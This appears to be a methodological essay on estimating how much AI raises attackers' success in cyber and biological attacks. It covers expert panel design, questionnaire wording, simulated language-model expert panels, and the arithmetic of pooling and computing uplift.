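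A future trial could test this with little extra work. Before the results came out, the organisers could ask 30 AI experts and 30 subject experts to estimate the chance that participants get correct instructions and the chance that they carry them out. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between the groups' averages would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of 10 or more would be hard to attribute to chance. The trial would have to record the two outcomes separately. If the AI experts' estimates were accurate for the instructions but much too high for the practical work, that would be direct evidence of the suspected error.

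## Dividing the questions between subject experts and AI experts

Few people know both the attack and AI well. Organisers can choose to recruit only those few, put subject experts and AI experts on one panel that answers every question, or give each group only the questions it is qualified to answer.

### Three kinds of panel

SaferAI looked for people who knew both AI and the subject area. Murray and colleagues kept the same experts for every quantity in a risk model, because estimating one quantity helps people estimate the others. Each expert does all of the reasoning, so no information is lost in passing it between two groups. But few people have both kinds of expertise, especially for biological attacks, and the nine who joined the ransomware study were a convenience sample. People who work on both cybersecurity and AI may also read the same reports and know one another, which makes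 a shared mistake more likely.

A mixed panel is easier to recruit, and its members can learn from one another. However, everyone answers even the questions they know least about, and a simple average counts those guesses as much as informed answers. The result depends on how many experts of each kind accepted the invitation. Suppose the subject experts all put an attacker's chance at some step at 10%, and the AI experts all put it at 40%. A panel of six subject experts and three AI experts would average 20%, while three subject experts and six AI experts would average 30%.

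In a divided panel, AI experts answer a question about the AI and subject experts answer one about the attack. The experts then have to guess much less, but the organisers have to describe the AI's help in terms that both groups understand the same way.

### Calculating the estimate from levels of help

The organisers first define a few levels of help that an attacker might get from the AI at one step. AI experts estimate how likely the attacker is to get each level from the model in question. Subject experts estimate the attacker's chance of success at each level, and don't need to know anything about the model. The with-AI estimate is the sum of the products:

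P(success with AI) = sum over all levels of P(level) × P(success given that level)

The levels must cover every case without overlapping, so that the AI experts' probabilities add up to 100%. Here is a constructed example, in which a novice attempts one laboratory step:

| Level of help | Probability of this level (AI experts) | Chance of success at this level (subject experts) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
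| No useful help | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Written guidance | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| Skilled interactive guidance | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| With-AI estimate | | | 14.5% |

The without-AI estimate is 5%, so the uplift is 9.5 percentage points. The subject experts give both the baseline and the success rate at each level, which keeps some of the precision of paired answers. More than two-thirds of the with-AI estimate comes from skilled interactive guidance, so the organisers should examine the two answers behind that share most closely.

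The calculation is also easy to update for a new model, because only the AI experts would need to meet again. If the new model raised the chance of skilled guidance to 70% and lowered the other two probabilities to 25% and 5%, the with-AI estimate would rise to about 20%.

Averages can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose the 40% in the example is the average for two AI experts who answered 20% and 60%, and the 25% is the average for two subject experts who answered 15% and 35%. If they agree about everything else except the chance of written guidance, which has to make up the remainder, the four possible pairs of experts give these with-AI estimates:

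| | Subject expert who says 15% | Subject expert who says 35% |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert who says 20% | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| AI expert who says 60% | 11.9% | 23.9% |

The four results still average 14.5%, but the highest is more than twice the lowest. Organisers should publish this spread along with the average.

### How the divided design can fail

The two groups may understand a level differently. To a subject expert, "skilled interactive guidance" might mean a supervisor who watches the work and steps in before the novice notices a problem. To an AI expert, it might mean a model that answers follow-up questions correctly. They could easily miss the difference because neither sees the other's question. If the AI experts had known what the subject experts had in mind, they might have put skilled guidance at 10% and written guidance at 80%:

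0.10 × 5% + 0.80 × 8% + 0.10 × 25% = 9.4%

The uplift would then be 4.4 points instead of 9.5, although nobody had changed their mind about what AI can do or how hard the work is.

To reduce this risk, organisers can define each level by things an observer could check, such as how often the advice is correct and whether the novice has to notice the fault first. They can then ask both groups to sort the same dozen conversations between novices and an AI into the levels. If the groups sort many of them differently, the definitions need more work.

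Help can also vary during a step. Suppose the step has two stages, and a novice completes each one 50% of the time with skilled guidance and 22% of the time with no help. The chance of completing both is 25% with skilled guidance throughout and about 5% with none, as in the example. If the AI gives skilled guidance at one stage and no help at the other, the chance is 11%. But an AI expert who knows that the help is skilled half the time might assign 50% to each level, which gives 15%. Estimating each stage separately would solve this problem but would require twice as many questions.

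Both groups also have to picture the same attackers. Novices who get skilled guidance out of a model are probably better than average at describing their problems, and perhaps at laboratory work too. A subject expert who pictures an average novice would then underestimate how likely novices with that level of guidance are to succeed. AI experts have to judge how much help a novice would get from the model, so they need to see how novices use it as well as how it scores on tests. Dividing the questions therefore reduces, but doesn't eliminate, each group's need to know about the other's subject.

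Bad advice can leave an attacker worse off than no advice. If half of the written guidance in the example were misleading and lowered the chance of success to 2%, the with-AI estimate would fall from 14.5% to 13%. Organisers who expect this should add a level for help that makes success less likely.

### Briefing a mixed panel

On a mixed panel, each group needs to learn about the other's subject before giving its first answers. Subject experts need a record of recent AI results, with dates, and preferably an hour watching a current model help someone with harmless work in their own field. AI experts need an account of the step from someone who has done similar work, including how long it takes and where people usually fail. Measured results, such as the success rates of novices in the Active Site trial, are especially useful.

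Each group can write the briefing for the other, as long as it gives evidence and leaves out its own estimates. For example, subject experts can write that most beginners fail at a certain stage, but not that AI won't change that, because the AI experts may copy their answer.

Both groups may also need practice with probabilities. Murray and colleagues gave their experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, which show people whether they are as accurate as they think. They also supplied historical rates, incident reports and similar past cases.

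### Finding the assumption behind a disagreement

In the ransomware study, superforecasters ran the online discussion between the two rounds of estimates and questioned the experts about their reasons. They are a sensible choice for this role because they are used to putting probabilities on uncertain events and, as outsiders to both professions, have less reason to defend either one's view. But they may miss a technical mistake, so it would help to have an adviser from each field available to check facts. Murray and colleagues did not run a comparison panel with other facilitators, so we can't tell from their study how much difference the superforecasters made.

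A facilitator can often locate a disagreement by splitting the question. Suppose an AI expert puts a novice's chance of completing some step at 50% and a virologist puts it at 10%. The facilitator asks both experts how likely the novice is to get correct instructions, and how likely the novice is to carry them out once they have them. If both answer 90% to the first question but 55% and 11% to the second, they agree about the instructions but disagree about the practical work. The facilitator can then ask the AI expert how the AI would help with that work, and the virologist whether such help would have prevented the failures they have seen.

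Experts' estimates can differ because they have different attacks in mind. In the ransomware study, estimates for the step of moving between machines varied widely, and the discussion suggested this was a reason. An intruder might exploit a weakness in the software or deceive an employee. The panel heard that even a fairly weak AI could help with deception, but only a strong one would help with exploiting the software. Two experts could therefore agree about the AI and still give very different estimates because each assumed a different route. A facilitator should ask which route each expert has in mind before asking why their numbers differ.

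The question about the number of criminal groups had a similar problem. Some experts were thinking about newcomers to ransomware, but another argument was that the number could also rise if existing groups of the same skill started attacking small companies. The facilitator can decide whether the question includes such groups, and the experts can then debate how many there would be.

Organisers should report each group's estimates for both rounds before pooling them. If subject experts say 10% and AI experts say 40%, a pooled estimate of 25% may be a figure nobody on the panel believes. Separate figures also show how the discussion changed each group's estimates. Suppose the AI experts come down to 15% after hearing where beginners fail. Their written reasons should mention that evidence, and if they don't, the AI experts may have deferred to the subject experts. If the organisers also want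 a single figure, they should choose the weights in advance, for example by giving each group half the weight regardless of its size.

### Simulated experts at SaferAI

Another response to the shortage of experts is to have language models stand in for them. Murray and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For each estimate, the model first analysed the test task that defined the AI's capability. It then gave an initial estimate, considered how wide the range should be, and gave a final answer. A human cybersecurity expert reviewed all the results for implausible figures.

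Murray and colleagues tested this method in four ways before relying on it. The simulated experts' estimates broadly distinguished hard Cybench tasks from easy ones, and the estimated uplift was higher for an AI that could solve harder tasks. The estimates also changed sensibly with the attacker's skill and the victim's defences, and they were close to those of one of the two human groups in the March 2025 pilot.

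The ransomware study allowed a fuller comparison because human experts had estimated the same values. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

These gaps grow when assessors multiply the estimates. If the simulated experts' estimates were 6% too low at each of six steps, the estimated chance of completing all six would be about 31% too low (0.94⁶ ≈ 0.69). If their estimates were 70% too low for both the number of groups and the attacks per group, the estimated total number of attacks would be 91% too low. This helps explain why the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

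The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because one model was playing all five. The simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell as the AI became more capable, even though they had been told that the AI could still solve every easier task. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged how relevant each task was to the attack, as one of the human experts in the pilot did. The model may also have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the researchers did when they ranked them.

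### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole procedure. Five simulated experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a security compliance officer, receive the same evidence and answer separately, giving their reasons. A language model acting as mediator summarises the answers without naming anyone, and the experts then revise their estimates.

Because nobody knows an attacker's true chance of success, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on something they could check. They took published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity tests, hid one score at a time, and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other scores and descriptions of the systems. This test used only one round of estimates. The third benchmark, CyberGym, covers 1,507 weaknesses in open-source software. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

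| Test | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Using the average of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates became much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and tests, so the simulated experts were using that information. Their uncertainty ranges were less accurate, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

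This is good evidence that language models can predict how well an AI will do on a test, but that is mainly the AI experts' job. The scores don't measure how often criminals succeed, and estimating a missing score from a list of similar ones is easier than estimating how much the AI adds to an attack.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore also compared simulated panels with human ones. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the higher human group by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels were again close to the humans for most probabilities, but not for quantities. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI:

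| Quantity | Supplied baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying each pair of medians gives about 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1, 158,000 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 12,000 for the human experts. The choice of language model changes the answer almost twentyfold. No simple correction would make simulated estimates match human ones, because SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower figures than the humans, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave far higher ones.

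Giving one model several roles does little to capture this uncertainty. On the ransomware questions, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points when the same model played different roles, and by 4.8 points when different models played the same role. After the mediator's summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five roles played by one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to five independent experts. Assessors who use simulated experts should include models from several developers and report the first-round estimates.

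The summary could also spread a mistake. One question asked for the average ransom, and the form stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The risk model needed the average among victims who pay, but four of the five experts simulated by Claude Opus 4.1 started from the average across all victims, which is $165,000. The fifth read the question correctly and answered $575,000 for the least capable AI, but cut this to $275,000 after learning that it was well above the other answers. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all five started close to $550,000. A human panel could make the same mistake, so a facilitator should find out why an unusual answer is different before the group treats it as an error.

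Finding ambiguous questions this way may be one of the best uses of simulated experts. The ransomware replication took about 11 minutes with either model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, so organisers can test and correct a questionnaire before taking up human experts' time.

Simulated panels can also update an old study. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about half the human median. When they added observations made after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by a further 11% to 28%. The new evidence changed the estimates but may not have made them more accurate.

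### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Simulated experts that agree with human ones may also share their mistakes. A simulated panel that matched the virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial, for example, would have overestimated the novices just as badly. Language models learn from text that such experts write and read, so shared mistakes are quite likely.

How well GPT-5.1 agrees with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. It was close to one of the pilot's two groups and therefore far from the other, and nobody knows which group was right. The comparison with the ransomware study isn't fully independent, because Fritz is an author of both papers.

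Consistency has the same limitation. SaferAI's simulated experts gave uplift estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the researchers described the same AI by its Cybench results and by its BountyBench results. That shows the method is stable, but its estimates could still be consistently wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and propose registering predictions before the results of cyber uplift trials come out. Human and simulated experts could predict the same trial to see which group came closer.

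### Language models judging the usefulness of AI

A language model that estimates AI uplift is assessing systems like itself. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the simulated estimates, and its Cybench score represented current AI. The questions identified the AI only by the tasks it could solve, but the model's training could still have affected its estimates of how much such a system would help a criminal. Training a model to be modest about its abilities might make its estimates too low, while training it on many warnings about misuse might make them too high. Human experts who work for AI companies may also be biased, but a panel can include experts who don't work for them.

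The results so far don't show whether such a bias exists. The large gap between GPT-5.1's and Claude Opus 4.1's estimates of quantities shows that at least one model is badly wrong, but the gap could come from different assumptions about criminals. Researchers could look for bias by asking each model about an AI and then about a human assistant with the same stated skills, speed and cost. If the model estimated much less uplift from the AI, it would have to name a relevant difference between the two. Researchers could also check whether models give different estimates for an AI from their own developer than for an equally capable one from a competitor.

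## Writing the questionnaire and checking the answers

Even well-chosen experts give unusable answers if they interpret a question differently. A good questionnaire states everything that affects the attacker's chance of success, so the expert only has to make the estimate.

### A model question set

This illustrative set uses an invented case whose attacker and target resemble those in SaferAI's ransomware study. A cybersecurity expert would need to check the details before anyone used the set.

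| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal group of about ten people has $1 million to spend and some ability to develop its own tools. |
| Target | The company has 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. It usually gets the basics of security right. In every situation, it has the defences that are typical of such companies in October 2026. |
| Attempt | The group has found a weakness in one of the company's internet-facing systems. An attempt begins when the group first tries to use it. |
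| Time limit | The group gives up after five working days. |
| Success | The group controls at least one machine inside the company's network for at least an hour. |
| Situation without AI | Neither the group nor anyone it hires uses a language model or a tool built on one. They can use search engines, but without AI-written summaries. |
| Situation with AI, level 1 | The group has had full use of an AI system for three months, paid for from its budget. The AI doesn't refuse requests and can run software, but has no inside knowledge of the company. More than nine times in ten, it solves security puzzles that take the fastest human team up to 11 minutes. It usually fails at harder ones. |
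| Situation with AI, level 2 | As level 1, except that the AI solves puzzles that take the fastest human team up to two hours. |
| Estimate | On average, how many of every 100 such attempts succeed? Give the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and your best guess. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true average lies between your lowest and highest numbers? |
| Reasons | What most often stops the group in this situation? What evidence did you use? What would change your mind? |

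Each expert would see one situation at a time, in random order, and commit to an answer before seeing the next.

The questionnaire defines "attempt" because published counts of attacks vary enormously. Murray and colleagues found one published figure of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. If 3,000 people were responsible, each would have made about 160,000 attempts that year, so the figure may well include every fraudulent email or automated scan. They instead counted only attempts to use a weakness in a particular system, and estimated about 200 a year for a group of ten. An expert who counted every scan would give a success rate far below 1%, while one who used the narrower definition might say 60%, even if they agreed about what criminals can do.

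The time limit matters because AI may mainly save time. If the group could keep trying for a year, it might succeed almost as often without AI as with it. In their baseline, Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attacks fail after about a day of one person's work, and that the longest take about ten days. Five working days is therefore generous for the first step.

Success at this step requires keeping control for an hour, so the question about the next step should assume the group has already done so. Otherwise, an expert could count the same early expulsion as a failure at both steps.

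Steps that happen several times in one attack need a different definition of success. For example, an intruder may move between machines many times. Murray and colleagues asked for a single probability covering all of those moves, which they acknowledge is hard to estimate. An easier question would be whether the intruder eventually reaches a particular place, such as the server that holds the company's files.

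### Three faulty questions and how to repair them

"How much would AI help?" is the most obvious example of a faulty question. Suppose the chance of success without AI is 60% and an expert answers "30%". That could mean 30 percentage points more, which gives 90%, 30% more successes, which gives 78%, or 30% fewer failures, which gives 72%. The expert might even mean that the attack takes 30% less time. The organisers can avoid this ambiguity by asking how many of every 100 attempts would succeed with and without AI, then doing the subtraction themselves.

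Another faulty form contains the questions "How likely is a skilled group to get in without AI?" and "How likely is a beginner to get in with AI?" Say a skilled group succeeds 60% of the time without AI, and a beginner succeeds 5% of the time without it and 35% with it. Comparing the two answers would suggest that AI lowers the chance of success by 25 points, when it raises the beginner's chance by 30. In the repaired form, both questions are about the beginner, one without AI and one with it. If the organisers also want to know about skilled groups, they need another pair of questions.

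The third fault is a capability condition that already assumes the step succeeds: "Suppose an AI system can break into small companies' networks. How likely is a group with this system to break into one?" The answer is close to 100% whatever the expert knows about security. A better condition describes an ability that falls short of the step, such as solving puzzles on an undefended test system. The expert must then judge how much that ability would help against a real company.

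Real studies can have a milder form of this problem. When the ransomware panel discussed breaking in, its members noted that the harder test tasks involved weaknesses that could by definition give an intruder access. They thought an AI able to solve those tasks could bring the chance of success close to 100%. That may be right, but only if the company has such a weakness, so organisers should specify in the question whether it does. They can test a draft on someone who knows nothing about the attack. If that person can work out the answer from the wording alone, the condition assumes too much.

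### Checking that experts understood the questions

Before estimating, the expert should restate in a sentence or two what the AI can do and name the simplest relevant problem it would probably fail to solve. Murray and colleagues asked their simulated experts a similar question about the AI's limits, and it would suit human experts too. An expert who writes that the level 1 system "can find a way into any company" has misread the condition and should reread it before giving a number.

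As two further checks about the attack, the expert names the main obstacle for a group without AI, then says which part of it the AI removes. The organisers should ask these questions only after the expert has committed to all the estimates, because they invite a comparison between the situations. If answering them changes the expert's mind, the organisers should record the new estimate beside the old one.

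Suppose an expert says the main obstacle is that the company may repair the weakness before the group can use it, and that AI would let the group act sooner. A large uplift then makes sense. If another expert names automated defences as the main obstacle, says AI would not help the group get past them, and still adds 25 points, the organisers should ask why. The expert may have a second obstacle in mind.

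Organisers can check whether an expert has restated what the AI can do correctly, because the form describes it. They can't check an opinion about the main obstacle in the same way, so they should only check whether it fits the expert's numbers.

### Unusual answers and what to ask about them

Some patterns in the returned answers suggest a mistake, but each can also reflect a reasonable belief:

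| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| The with-AI figure is below the without-AI one | The AI's mistakes waste time or alert the company | "What goes wrong with the AI that would not go wrong without it?" |
| The figure is the same at every capability level | Something that AI can't affect decides the result | "What would an AI system have to do to change your answer?" |
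| The uplift is the same at every step | The same skill limits the group throughout, and AI supplies it | "If the group could use the AI at only one step, which should it choose, and why?" |
| The range is no wider for an unfamiliar AI system | The best guess is near 100%, or the result depends mostly on the company | "What is the most surprising effect this AI could have here, and does your range allow for it?" |
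| A reason contradicts the stated condition | The expert worded it loosely, or it played no part in the estimate | "If this problem never occurred, would your number change?" |

The replies should make it possible to tell most mistakes from real beliefs. An expert who gave the same figure at every level might say that only an AI able to run software could make a difference. The form says that the AI can run software, so the expert has missed part of the condition. If the expert instead says that the company's spending on security decides the result, the identical answers can be kept.

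Ranges need particular care. Murray and colleagues calculated total risk from the human panel's answers, and the results included more extreme possibilities as the AI became more capable. That is sensible, because nobody has seen the most capable systems in use. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear trend and was lowest for current AI. But a range for a single probability can reasonably narrow as it approaches 100%. For example, an expert might say 40% to 80% without AI and 90% to 99% with a very strong system.

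If most of the experts give the same unusual pattern of answers, the organisers should check the questionnaire for faults before doubting the experts. Murray and colleagues suggest that if uplift is low for every task in a test, the test may not suit the step, or its tasks may not cover a wide enough range of difficulty.

Organisers should ask follow-up questions privately, before the group discussion, so that an expert can correct a slip without being influenced by the others. They should also question a random selection of ordinary answers, because some of those will be wrong too, and because experts will soon learn to avoid unusual answers if only those are questioned.

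### Letting answers fall as capability rises

An online form can easily reject any estimate that is lower than the one for a weaker AI system. This seems logical, since a stronger system in such a series can do everything that a weaker one can. But the rule can create uplift out of nothing. Suppose an expert thinks that AI makes no difference at some step, and answers a little inconsistently over five levels:

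60%, 64%, 58%, 61%, 57%

If the form raises each answer to at least the level of the one before, the series becomes:

60%, 64%, 64%, 64%, 64%

The top level now shows a gain of 4 points over the lowest, although the expert believes there is none. Random errors in the other direction don't cancel this out, because the rule only raises answers.

The rule would also hide misunderstandings. In the ransomware panel's discussion of breaking in, some experts thought one test task might bring more uplift than later, harder ones, because it was closer to the systems the group would attack. If their estimates dropped for the harder tasks, the organisers would know that these experts were judging the task itself instead of the AI's general ability. The organisers could then remind them that the stronger AI can also solve the easier task, and ask whether they still want to give the lower figure. If an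 expert still does, perhaps because a group with a very capable system might take more risks, the organisers should accept the answer and publish the reason.

### How many answers to ask for

The ransomware panel estimated ten factors at five capability levels, so each expert gave 50 answers per round, each with four numbers and a written reason. At an assumed ten minutes per answer, that takes more than eight hours per round, or nearly 17 hours for two rounds, before any time for reading and discussion. Murray and colleagues say that one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. A shorter form would take less time and might also produce better answers, because tired experts are probably more likely to add the same amount every time.

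Questions about steps where AI can make little difference are the first to cut. Murray and colleagues left out steps with a baseline of 85% or more. Their ransomware model has 11 attack steps, but the panel estimated uplift for only five, along with the chance that the victim pays. Asking about the other six would have added 30 answers per round.

Small gains can add up, however. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all four is about 66%, so an AI system that made all four certain would raise the chance of completing the whole attack by about half. A questionnaire that left out those steps would not measure this gain. A single question about the chance of completing all four would measure it with a quarter of the work.

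Organisers can next reduce the number of capability levels for factors that depend mainly on the victim. If they asked about the ransom, the recovery cost and the chance of payment only at the lowest and highest levels, these factors would need six answers instead of 15, and the total would fall from 50 to 41. If the two answers for a factor were far apart, they could then ask about the levels in between. Steps such as breaking in need more levels, because experts may expect a sudden jump from one level to the next. SaferAI had already made a similar cut because time was short, asking its human panel to consider five tasks from each test instead of the ten its simulated experts considered.

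Organisers could also save time by asking for fewer written reasons. An expert could give one reason per factor and explain any sudden change between levels, which would reduce 50 reasons to about ten. In the second round, experts could revisit only the answers the discussion made them doubt. Organisers should keep the without-AI estimate, the ranges and the comprehension checks, because these help them tell a mistake from an opinion.

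### What to publish with the results

Readers can judge an estimate only if they know how the organisers obtained it. A published study should include:

- the full wording of the questions, instructions and any baselines supplied
- the dates of both rounds, and any date that the experts had to assume
- the AI models each expert had used, and when
- each expert's estimates before and after the discussion, without names
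- how many people the organisers invited, how many took part, and which answers the organisers excluded and why
- the follow-up questions, and any answers that changed because of them

The instructions can matter as much as the questions. In one published prompt, Murray and colleagues told their simulated experts to "account for real-world friction" and said that the AI's errors make failure more likely. If the researchers used the same prompt for the espionage scenario, the simulated experts who cited friction there may have been repeating the instruction rather than reaching their own conclusion. Readers can consider this only because the researchers published the prompt.

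A single publication date can also mislead. Another of the published prompts told the simulated experts to assume it was June 2025, but the test scores used for current AI ran to October, and the results came out in December. The list of models that experts had used similarly lets readers see whether the lowest estimates came from people who last tried a chatbot in 2024.

Final estimates alone can make a panel look more united than it was. If one expert moves from 80% to 40% after the discussion and joins the rest of the panel, the final figures don't show the earlier disagreement. With only nine experts, readers may be able to work out who said what even without names, so organisers should agree with the panel in advance on what to publish. For biological attacks, some written reasons may be too sensitive to release. The organisers can then publish the numbers with a summary of the reasons,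 and state what kind of material they left out.

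## Calculating uplift from the paired answers

Each expert gives two estimates for each step, one without AI and one with it. The organisers can compare the two in several ways, and their choice of method affects which steps AI seems to help most.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

If B is the chance of success without AI and W is the chance with it, the three usual measures are:

Difference = W − B

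Ratio = W ÷ B

Odds ratio = [W ÷ (1 − W)] ÷ [B ÷ (1 − B)]

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. Here are the three measures for an invented attack with four steps:

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.00 | 3.50 |
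| 3 | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Step 2 has the largest uplift on every measure, but the order of steps 1 and 3 depends on the measure. Their differences are equal, step 3 has a slightly higher ratio, and step 1 has a much higher odds ratio because AI halves the failure rate at that step.

The difference is the easiest to explain, since it gives the number of extra successes among every 100 attackers who reach the step. The ratio is the most convenient for a chain of steps. The odds ratio has no ceiling, which makes it useful for applying a trial's result to people with a different baseline. Doubling a 90% chance is impossible, but an odds ratio of 3.5 raises it to about 97%. This assumes that AI multiplies both groups' odds by the same amount, which may not be true. People also easily misread an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.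 At step 2, the odds ratio is 3.5, but AI only doubles attackers' chance of success.

### From the steps to the whole attack

Multiplying the estimates along the chain gives the chance of completing the attack:

Without AI: 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 10.8%

With AI: 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.80 = 25.1%

The uplift for the whole attack is 14.3 points, or a ratio of 2.3, which is the product of the four step ratios. The step differences, however, add up to 40 points rather than 14.3, and the step odds ratios multiply to about 9, while the odds ratio for the whole attack is only 2.8.

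It is harder to say how much of the 14.3 points each step supplies. If AI helped only at step 2, the chance of completing the attack would rise by 10.8 points. Help only at step 1 would add 0.6 points, and help only at step 3 would add 1.1. These gains add up to 12.5 points, and the other 1.8 appear only when AI helps at more than one step. Logarithms avoid this leftover because they turn multiplication into addition:

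ln 2.32 = 0.054 + 0.693 + 0.095 + 0 = 0.842

Step 2 supplies 0.693 of the 0.842, or about 82% of the increase. Step 3 supplies 11% and step 1 supplies 6%.

Murray and colleagues divide the uplift in their cyber models among the factors using Shapley values, which credit each factor with its average effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Because the factors multiply, this reduces to the logarithm of each factor's ratio. They then scale the results so that the shares total 100%, ignoring minus signs. A step where AI lowers the chance of success gets a negative share.

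These shares don't show how large the total uplift is, since 82% could be 82% of a tenfold increase or of one too small to matter. They also don't show where a defender should act. Step 4 has no share of the uplift, but cutting the attacker's chance of success there from 80% to 40% would halve the success rate of the whole attack, with or without AI.

### When AI changes who reaches a step

Each estimate in the chain has to assume success at all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues mention only the previous step in their questions, which is enough if nobody can reach a step without completing all the ones before it. If attackers can skip or reorder steps, each question should mention all the earlier steps.

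Even with the right wording, the attackers who reach a step with AI may differ from those who reach it without. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack with two steps:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pass step one | 10 | 40 |
| Pass step two | 6 | 13 |
| Success rate at step two | 60% | 32.5% |

Without AI, only ten attackers, all skilled, pass step one, and six of them pass step two, which completes the attack. With AI, the same ten pass step one, and seven of them pass step two. Another 30 people, all novices, pass step one only because of AI, and six of them pass step two. The overall success rate at step two falls from 60% to about 33%, even though AI helped the skilled attackers at that step and the number of completed attacks rose from six to 13.

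The ratios for the two steps are 4 and 0.54, which multiply to the correct total of about 2.2. But an assessor who looked at step two alone would conclude that AI hinders attackers there. A worse error occurs if the expert has only skilled attackers in mind and answers 70% for step two. Multiplying 40% by 70% predicts 28 completed attacks instead of 13.

Organisers can avoid both errors by estimating a separate chain for each type of attacker and adding up the completed attacks. All ten skilled attackers pass step one and 70% of them pass step two, while a third of the 90 novices pass step one and 20% of those pass step two. The total is 7 + 6 = 13 completed attacks, and organisers can also see how AI affects each group. This method requires asking twice as many questions.

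SaferAI instead describes one type of attacker and includes newcomers in the number of attackers. This works if newcomers with AI are as capable as the attackers described. If they are weaker, they need a separate scenario, because the model would otherwise overestimate their chance of success by using the established group's.

### Pooling the experts' answers

The gap between a panel's two medians can exaggerate the uplift its members expect, as the forecasts of the Active Site trial may have done. It can even have the wrong sign:

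| Expert | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| B | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| C | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Median | 30% | 25% | +10 points |

Subtracting the medians gives an uplift of −5 points, although two of the three experts expect AI to raise the chance of success by 10 points. This is another reason to calculate each expert's uplift before pooling.

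Averaging the experts' estimates before or after subtracting gives the same uplift, which is 5 points here. The order does matter for ratios. The average of the three experts' ratios is 1.34, while the ratio of their average estimates is 1.17. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1.26 in either order, which is a good reason to pool ratios that way.

To calculate the uplift for a whole attack, organisers usually have a computer draw thousands of sets of values from the experts' answers. Each set has to come from one expert. Suppose an attack has two equally hard steps, and two experts disagree about how capable attackers are:

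| | Each step without AI | Each step with AI | Both steps without AI | Both steps with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 20% | 30% | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| Second expert | 80% | 90% | 64% | 81% | 17 points |

The average uplift is 11 points, and both experts think that AI helps. If the computer instead draws the without-AI and with-AI totals independently, half of its draws combine one expert's baseline with the other's with-AI estimate. In a quarter of all draws, AI adds 77 points, and in another quarter it removes 55. The average difference is still 11 points, but the range includes effects that neither expert believes in. The average ratio, which should be about 1.8, rises to 6.

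Mixing experts between steps causes a different error. The average chance of completing both steps without AI is 34% if each expert's answers are kept together, but 25% if an expert is picked afresh for each step. An expert who rates attackers highly at one step probably does so at the next, and mixing the answers loses this connection. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by picking one expert at random each time, with equal probability, and taking every factor from that expert.

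The same issue arises within one expert's ranges. An expert who doesn't know how good the company's defences are might say 40% to 80% without AI and 55% to 90% with it. If the defences are weak, both true values are probably near the top of their ranges, so a draw that combines 80% without AI and 55% with it makes little sense. If each range has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 14 points when the draws are independent, but only 6 points when the two values have a correlation of 0.8.

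A reasonable procedure has five stages:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. For each step, draw a value from the expert's without-AI range and take the value at the same percentile of the with-AI range.
3. Multiply each set of values along the chain.
4. Record the difference and the ratio between the two totals.
5. Repeat this many thousands of times, then report the median and the spread.

Using the same percentile for both values assumes that they always move together, which is probably too strong. Repeating the calculation but drawing that expert's two values independently shows how much the assumption matters.

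SaferAI could not pair the answers this way because its experts never gave their own baselines. Murray and colleagues divide the average risk with AI by the average risk in the supplied baseline. Their error bars show only the spread of the risk with AI, so they leave out uncertainty about the baseline, which is considerable where the data are thin.

### Results across nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues report two main ratios:

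Efficacy uplift = expected chance of success with AI ÷ expected chance without AI

Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

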